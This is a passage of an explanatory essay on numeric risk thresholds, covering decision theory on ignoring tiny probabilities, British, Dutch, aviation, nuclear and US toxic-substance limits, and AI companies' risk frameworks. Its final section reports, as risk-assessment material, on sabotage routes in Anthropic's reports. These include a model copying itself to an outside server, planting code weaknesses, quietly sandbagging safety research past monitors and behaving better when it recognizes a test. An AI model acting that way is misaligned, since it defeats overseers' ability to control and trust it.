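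| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B never pays less than A, and it pays more if the number is 50. Suppose the threshold is 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. The $100 prize has a probability of 1% in A and 2% in B, so the player ignores it in both and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A is then worth (50/99) × $10, or $5.05, and B is worth (49/98) × $10, or $5.00. The player chooses A, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because there is no tie.

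### The price of every alternative

Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every other policy has comparable problems. If they are right, these objections don't settle the matter. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, her chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10^21.

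Beckstead and Thomas would call her reckless if she accepts every exchange and timid if she refuses one, because refusing means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to hold that every ticket is better than the one before it but the last is no better than the first.

A threshold is a timid policy. If the woman values every year equally and has Buffon's threshold, she accepts the first 9,205 exchanges. She has then given up one guaranteed year of life for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^9,205 years, which already looks reckless. Yet she refuses the next exchange, which offers ten times as many years at almost the same odds. A chance of helping one person can likewise outrank a very slightly smaller chance of helping 10^80 people, if only the smaller chance falls below the threshold. A vague threshold blurs the point at which this happens,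 but a benefit with a probability clearly above it still outranks any benefit with a probability clearly below it.

Other timid policies put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. They don't need a probability threshold, but they give odd results even for a coin toss. If 10^10 happy years is already close to the limit, raising the prize for heads from 10^10 to 10^80 years adds almost nothing. It could then be wrong to accept one extra hour of misery on tails in exchange. The value of helping a billion poor people could also depend on how well life had gone in distant galaxies, because that would affect how close the world already was to the limit.

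Anyone who accepts a reckless theory must pay Pascal's mugger if he promises enough. On weak further assumptions, they must also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Expected utility theory without an upper limit on value is reckless. The objections to a threshold therefore don't show that expected utility theory is right, but they do show that a threshold needs a better defense than that it avoids absurd conclusions.

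### Applying the threshold to more at once

The simplest repair adds up probabilities before comparing them with the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the worst ones as long as their combined probability is no higher than the threshold, and does the same with the best ones. The ignored outcomes can still break ties. Tail discounting answers Pruss's question about which improbable outcomes to drop. The house buyer can no longer ignore both types of asbestos, because their combined probability of 1 in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, but if one type is worse, the buyer still ignores that one. Kosonen shows that tail discounting also avoids the dominance problems above.

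It still treats each choice separately, so it does nothing about risks that build up over many choices. It also leaves people open to a form of exploitation known as a money pump. Consider a woman with Buffon's threshold who has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a second stage, where she can take either $500 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 million. At the second stage she would take the gamble, because 1 in 1,000 is above her threshold. Before the first stage, however, her overall chance of winning the million is only 1 in 100,000, so she ignores it and prefers the $500. Knowing what she would choose later, she pays $1 to have the gamble removed, though she could have kept the dollar and declined the gamble. Kosonen considers money pumps one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting. Cibinel (2023) adds that tail discounting leads either to nearly fanatical choices or to circular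 preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

To repair the de minimis principle, Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a 20-minute bus ride takes two hours. An unlucky poker hand needs none, however improbable it is. Finding either type of asbestos is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type, so splitting the risk makes no difference. But Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* that extreme levels of radon are both more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary ones, so this rule could let people ignore the worst cases. The dominance problem also returns if the children's rare condition is abnormal. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*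 describes these risks as ones that people may legitimately ignore but are free to consider. The committee may then choose the safer paint, but under the theory it still wouldn't be irrational to choose the other one.

**Whole strategies.** Monton and Nicholas Smith recommend judging similar choices together. A man who considers ten years of daily risks at once sees a 31% chance of death and can't ignore it. This answers the objection about one person's repeated choices if he can say which choices belong together. But it also means he can ignore far fewer risks. If he faces 10,000 risky choices in his life and applies a threshold of 1 in 10,000 to all of them combined, he can ignore the risks only if they average less than about 1 in 100 million per choice. The woman in the money pump could protect herself by deciding on the $500 in advance, but she would have to keep to that plan when she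 preferred the gamble.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think regulators face a dilemma. If a regulator applies the threshold to one town or one chemical at a time, it may ignore risks that together are almost certain to kill someone. If it applies the threshold to the whole population over time, it has to predict which other chemicals companies will introduce later, which nobody can do. The dilemma is less severe than they suggest, because a regulator can cap the total risk and leave room under the cap for future products. But it must then estimate and add up the small risks, which is the work that regulators hoped to avoid by ignoring them.

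**All actors.** Under Kosonen's final repair, people consider whether everyone facing similar choices could together make a difference. The operators of the defense stations would then fire. People could still refuse the mugger, because he either has magical powers or doesn't, so a million people who pay him are no likelier to be rewarded than one. For the same reason, the repair doesn't help with a single improbable event that would kill everyone.

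It also makes the right choice depend on how many other people face the same one. An operator should fire if thousands of others have the same opportunity, but not if hers is the only station, even though her own chance of success is the same. If the others might include future generations or people on distant planets, she can't know how many there are.

Kosonen applies the repair to a donor with $10,000. She assumes the money could either save two lives through a malaria charity or reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 1 in 10 billion. A donor whose threshold is above 1 in 10 billion would ignore the reduction in risk. But $1 billion from many donors would reduce the chance by 1 in 100,000, which Kosonen considers too large to ignore. The reduction from the single donation is already above Monton's threshold, but even the reduction from the full $1 billion is below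 Buffon's.

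## How safety regulators set numeric limits

Safety regulators decide which risks to forbid, which to reduce and which to leave alone, and several have expressed these decisions as numbers. Britain's numbers go back to a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on "the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power for the public and Parliament to debate. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 it set out a version for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission that oversaw HSE, said at the launch that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

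### Three bands of risk

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, and the operator must reduce it or stop the activity unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually ask for more precautions.

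For workers, the top band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, it starts at 1 in 10,000. The bottom band covers risks below 1 in a million per year for both groups. HSE chose that figure because it is tiny compared with a person's total risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime, and because people already accept similar risks from gas and electricity.

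The scheme combines three principles that work badly alone. The first is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. This justifies the upper limit but can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. The second, weighing costs against benefits, avoids that problem but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. The third, requiring the best available technology, ignores cost and would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories.

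Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, a British worker's yearly chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. HSE wrote that the limits "rarely bite", partly because it had set them for the activities hardest to control. Some workers may face much more danger than their industry's average, but even a farm worker with ten times the average risk would have been under the limit.

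Regulators sometimes act even when the risk is low. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the bottom band, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licenses for adventure companies, although few people had died in such activities. HSE calls its numbers guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense".

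British employers must take any reasonably practicable precaution, however small the risk, so the bottom band is not a de minimis rule of the kind philosophers debate. An employer facing Lundgren and Stefánsson's choice between two paints would have to buy the safer one if it cost no more.

### How much a precaution may cost

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could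 kill 150 people clearly would not.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company buys a precaution if the benefit B exceeds the cost C. Under ALARP it must buy the precaution unless

C > D × B,

where D is a factor greater than 1. The courts have never given a value for D, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE does report some rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry. D is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

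Suppose a barrier would halve the annual chance of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years it would save 0.1 lives on average. If the analyst values each life saved at £2 million and ignores discounting, the benefit is £200,000. If the barrier costs £1 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. It also fails with D = 2, which would justify spending only £400,000. With D = 10, the company would have to spend up to £2 million, so it must build the barrier.

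ALARP does not correspond to any fixed probability, because two plants with the same risk can have different duties if a cheap improvement is available at only one of them. HSE also does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than established good practice, so a machine needs its guard even if someone uses the machine for only a minute.

### Accidents that kill many people

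A facility can meet a limit on individual risk and still be capable of an accident that kills a whole neighborhood at once. To show this risk, analysts draw an F–N curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Suppose a chemical plant could have three accidents. One would kill 5 people and happen once in 1,000 years on average, another would kill 60 and happen once in 10,000 years, and the worst would kill 400 and happen once in 100,000 years. The frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people is the sum of the last two frequencies, or about once in 9,000 years.

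HSE considers such accidents intolerable at a single industrial site if the chance of one is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year, so this plant would pass. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside a cluster of hazardous industrial sites. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies this political judgment about one place to other industrial sites, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. By 2009 HSE had estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit.

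Analysts usually extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths by drawing a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, which gives F = 0.01/N. The Netherlands used a line with a slope of −2, F = 0.001/N².

| Deaths | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
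| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The slope determines how much extra weight a regulator gives to deaths that happen together. A site exactly on the British line would average about one death every 43 years from accidents that kill 10 to 100 people, and the same from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. On the Dutch line, the larger accidents could cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones. Supporters of a steep slope argue that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, by overwhelming hospitals and destroying a community. Opponents reply that spending more to prevent a death in a disaster than a death on a building site saves fewer people for the same money. HSE found no generally agreed weights for such comparisons.

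Dutch authorities could exceed their line if they gave reasons. A new planning law, in force since January 2024, relies on zones around hazardous sites and no longer requires planners to calculate the curve. The Dutch limit on individual risk is stricter in law. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists it as 1 in a million per year for new facilities, which is also the level at which British inspectors usually stop asking for further risk reduction.

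### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators derived their limit for catastrophic failures from the accident record. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators decided that systems on new aircraft should do no worse, so all their failures together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours.

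That total was inconvenient for engineers, because nobody could check it until every system on the airplane was complete. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane has about 100 possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The European regulator acknowledges in its guidance that the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was arbitrary. An airplane with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original total. In practice, many conditions are probably far below the limit, so the total may still be met.

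The American regulation requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any design in which a single failure could cause one. It gives no number, but the FAA's guidance sets the limit at 1 in a billion per hour. Less severe failures can happen more often, up to 1 in 10 million per hour for a "hazardous" condition and 1 in 100,000 for a "major" one. An engineer who classifies a catastrophic condition as major therefore applies a limit 10,000 times too high.

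Nobody can test an airplane for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. If an airplane has two independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand also disables the other system, both will fail about once in 50 million hours, which is 20 times the limit of once in a billion hours. For software, engineers follow a development process that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse, instead of assigning a failure probability.

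### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goals on the risks that people near a reactor already face. Its policy statement *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death, and that running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of death from cancer. Americans at the time had about a 5 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goals therefore correspond to an added yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million for accidental death and 2 in a million for death from cancer.

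Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, wind and evacuation, so the NRC mostly uses two simpler measures. One is the frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt, with a target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The other is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material before people can evacuate, with a target of 1 in 100,000. For new designs, the NRC wants the frequency of any large release to be below 1 in a million.

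In a 2007 feasibility study, NRC staff checked that these targets satisfy the goals. They estimated that a large early release would give someone living nearby at most a 3% chance of a prompt death. Multiplying the two gives

10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

which is below the goal of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The health goals cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused no prompt radiation deaths, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. A plant could meet both goals and still pose a risk of an evacuation on that scale.

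Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear licensing from HSE, has used the same boundaries as HSE for the risk to a member of the public, as Koessler and colleagues report. In its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), ONR adds two figures for large accidents. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer years later, should be below 1 in 100,000 per year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. The first figure is ten times stricter than the British limit for chemical plants.

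### Significant risk in American law

Congress and the courts decide what American regulators of toxic substances must show to justify a limit. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1, and the oil industry sued. OSHA had argued that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as they feasibly can.

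The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA must show a significant risk before setting a limit. As examples, he wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". It differed from the Delaney clause, which made any cancer risk from an additive unlawful.

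OSHA has since treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over a 45-year working life as significant. HSE's upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year. A person who worked at HSE's limit for 45 years would have a 4.4% chance of being killed, about 44 times the level OSHA treats as significant.

OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. It calculated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life would cause about 95 leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and exposure to 1 ppm about 10. The new limit still left a risk ten times the benchmark of 1 per 1,000, because OSHA did not think industry could feasibly do better. OSHA thus uses the benchmark to decide whether it may regulate a risk, but sets the limit according to what is feasible.

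When the EPA cleans up a contaminated site, it generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and it starts by aiming for 1 in a million. For toxic air pollution, it has presumed since 1989 that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

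The EPA's range is for risk over 70 years. The top of the range works out to about 1 in 700,000 per year, which is close to HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, and the bottom to 1 in 70 million. The comparison is rough, because the EPA counts cancer cases instead of deaths and uses cautious estimates that probably overstate the risk.

### Reforms since 2025

Governments that want more nuclear power have begun to change how regulators use these limits. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that a British taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton called for a "radical reset" in November 2025. One proposal was to replace the test of gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that the idea has judicial support. In *Baker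 v. Quantum* (2011), a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law.

The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) said the government would not change HSE's three bands or the legal limits on radiation dose, but would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and ask experts how the nuclear industry should apply the bands. Its main example of excessive caution was ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

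The target is HSE's 1 in a million in another form. Regulators assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, at about 5% per sievert, so

0.00002 sieverts × 5% per sievert = 1 in a million.

The same formula gives the average dose of 2.6 millisieverts a risk of about 1.3 in 10,000 per year, which is above HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public. Reformers see this as evidence that the target is far too strict. But about half of the average dose comes from radon, a gas that causes lung cancer, so the comparison could also mean that people tolerate a natural risk they would not allow a company to impose. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks.

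*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the government was more than 90 days late with its definitions of risk by the end of September. In its draft of new assessment principles, ONR (2026) proposes to call its numerical targets "risk indicators" and to rename its lower, ideal figures "Regulatory Focus Levels". The final version is due in December 2026.

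President Trump ordered an overhaul of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025. In July 2026, the NRC proposed to drop its rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC would replace the rule with a "graded approach" and leave the maximum doses unchanged. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says the rule was "a fair idea" but had pushed companies into ever stricter measures. The proposal concerns radiation doses and is separate from the NRC's safety goals for accidents.

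Both countries have kept their upper limits, but the reforms weaken the duty to go below them. That duty matters more than the limits in most workplaces, because few come near them. Protection could therefore fall considerably without any change to the numbers in this table.

| Limit | Harm | Legal force | Origin | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of one person | Guideline; the ALARP duty is law | Comparison with everyday and industrial risks | Bands unchanged; new definitions pending for nuclear sites |
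| Britain: 1 in 5,000 per year for one site | 50 or more deaths | Guideline | Ministers' decision on Canvey Island | HSE still publishes the guidance |
| Netherlands: 0.001/N² per year for one site | N or more deaths | Guideline | Government policy on major hazards | Calculation no longer required since 2024 |
| Britain: 1 in 100,000 per year for one nuclear site | 100 or more deaths, including later cancers | Regulator's guidance | Stricter extension of HSE's scheme | Under revision |
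| Aviation: 1 in a billion per flight hour for one failure condition | Usually loss of the airplane | Guidance on a binding rule | Accident record, divided among systems | US guidance reissued in 2024 |
| US reactors: 0.1% of other risks; core damage 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Death of a neighbor; melting fuel | Policy goal | Background death rates | Outside the 2026 dose proposal |
| US workplaces: 1 in 1,000 per working life | Death or serious illness | Agency practice under a Supreme Court ruling | Justice Stevens's example | The ruling remains a precedent |
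| US pollution: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million per lifetime | One person's cancer | Regulation for cleanups; policy for air | Agency judgment after court cases | Still the EPA's working range |

These regulators all started from risks that people already lived with, such as plane crashes or the factories on Canvey Island, rather than working out from first principles how much risk people should bear. They expected new technology to match those risks or to add only a small fraction to them. This approach works for familiar hazards with a record of accidents, and advanced AI does not yet have such a record. It also requires a regulator with the power to ground an airplane or close a reactor. The limits are mostly design targets, and engineers use analysis to show that a design meets them long before there is enough operating experience to check.

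### Targets and accident records

By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough check on accident rates. Five reactors had suffered severe core damage in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. Including partial fuel melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, raises the rate to about one damaged core per 2,500 reactor-years.

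The NRC's target of 1 in 10,000 per year would imply about two accidents in that time. At that rate, three or more would happen by chance about one time in three, so three accidents don't show that the world's reactors missed the target. They are evidence against a much lower figure, however. If the average reactor's risk were 1 in 100,000 per year, a typical estimate for many modern plants, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 1 in 900. Many of the reactor-years in the total come from older designs, and Chernobyl's reactor lacked a Western-style containment building, so new reactors may be that safe, but the record is too short to tell.

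The analysis for Fukushima underestimated the danger from outside the reactor. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but the one that arrived was about 14 meters high. It flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once, so calculations that assumed the generators would fail independently were of little use.

The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in about 6 million flights. The average flight lasts more than two hours, so this rate is at least ten times lower than the one serious accident per million flight hours that regulators started from. Better training, air traffic control and weather forecasts contributed to the improvement, as did the design limit.

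The Boeing 737 MAX far exceeded the failure limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The type had flown for roughly a million hours by the second crash. If the MCAS failure had met the limit, the chance of two such crashes in that time would have been about 1 in 2 million.

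Boeing had never tried to meet that limit for MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. A major condition may occur once in 100,000 hours, or about ten times in a million hours, so two activations were well within the allowance. Even a correct calculation could have given no protection, because the assumption about the pilots was wrong.

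The FAA's new estimate in December 2018, after the first crash, was that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond, and it let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet after the second crash. The FAA let it return in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once.

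## What AI developers and AI law accept today

Aviation and nuclear regulators publish the frequency of disasters they are willing to accept. AI companies publish safety policies but rarely state in them how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored only 52% overall.

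These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from how careful they are. A company can hold itself to a strict standard that it never publishes, as OpenAI did, or publish a number that has little to do with catastrophe, as xAI did.

### Anthropic's ratings

In October 2025 Anthropic published its first assessment of what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own against the company's intentions and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" for Claude Opus 4. HSE used a similar phrase, "not altogether negligible", for a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Anthropic gave no number and did not say whether it meant the risk per year or over the whole time the model was in use.

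Bowman and colleagues called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because the latter might suggest that they had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, which they were not claiming. Samuel Bowman gave another reason in his 2025 talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. He said that in other fields a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failures, and that AI safety "is not there yet".

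Bowman's team had first planned to argue separately that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it had no dangerous goals, and that the company would catch it if it tried. Three independent arguments could together have supported a very low risk estimate, but none was strong enough. Without monitoring, Bowman said, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly sure that they had no hidden long-term plans, but he could not rule out that an unusual situation would occasionally make one behave abnormally. And no leading company had all the monitoring it would need. The team instead listed nine routes to a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely.

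Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, used the same method with eight routes and called the risk "very low but not negligible". On one route, the model copies itself to an outside server. On another, it plants weaknesses in the company's code for later models to exploit. Anthropic rated the protections on each route as weak, moderate or strong. It rated monitoring as weak protection against the model quietly doing poor work on safety research, for example, because the model might do this without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning. For that route, Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that the model had no goals that would lead it to do such work.

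Nobody can add up ratings like these. If each of the eight routes had a 1 in a million chance per year of leading to a catastrophe, the total would be below 1 in 100,000, but it would be almost 1% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. A reasonable person could call either total "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed both assessments and agreed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that some of the conclusions might be overconfident. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised doubts about the case for Opus 4.6, mainly because the model might behave better when it recognizes a test and because Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limits of the model's abilities. METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a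 major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR also noted that Anthropic never specified what kind or amount of misbehavior would count as a sign of dangerous goals. A reader therefore can't tell which test results would have changed the rating.

The two organizations have disagreed about a different risk, that AI models could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

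Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, has risen by one step since 2025.

| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "low", corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Models that Anthropic had in July | "low" |
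| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected a mistake in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, the document that describes the new model and its tests. The summary had said that Anthropic's assessment "remains that risk is low", and Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the card. Readers can't tell from these words whether the mistake mattered. If the summary had given 1% and the rest of the card 0.1%, they would have known that the summary was off by a factor of ten.

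Two months later Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an assessor was sure that a risk was 1 in 100,000 and now thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall estimate rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase, even though the most likely value has not changed. Nobody can tell from the words "very low" and "low" whether Anthropic's estimate rose that much or only doubled.

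Outsiders also can't tell from the words what level of risk would have stopped a release. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 after raising the rating, so it evidently accepts a "low" risk. Axios reported that the company held back Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but a company can have many reasons not to sell a model. If Anthropic has set a level that would block a release, outsiders can infer only that it is above "low".

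Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was low. He wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for such decisions but that close calls are "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. His example is a test of whether the model could help experts develop novel biological weapons. Graders estimated that the work experts did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what score would have crossed it.

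The outside checks on these ratings vary in depth. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw an unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published.

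### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sorts models by what they can do, with three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has not yet set tiers for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation.

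In biology, a Tier 1 model gives experts only minor help. A Tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could use laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process without an expert. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests, and a Tier 3 model can evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

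Before a release, OpenAI runs proxy tests for these abilities. A low score can help show that a model has not reached a tier, while a high score leads to closer checks, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it than the testers did. It then uses all the evidence it has to make a "holistic judgment" about the tier.

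OpenAI next considers the risk that remains after safeguards are in place (the residual risk), including how likely and how large the harm would be. If that risk exceeds "acceptable levels", the company does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The framework gives no probability for an acceptable level. Its tiers describe how dangerous a model would be without safeguards and set no limit on the risk that remains with them.

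OpenAI also adds "safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This can lead to stronger safeguards sooner, but nobody outside the company can say how large the margin is. In engineering, a safety margin is usually a measured distance from a limit, as when a bridge can carry three times its expected load.

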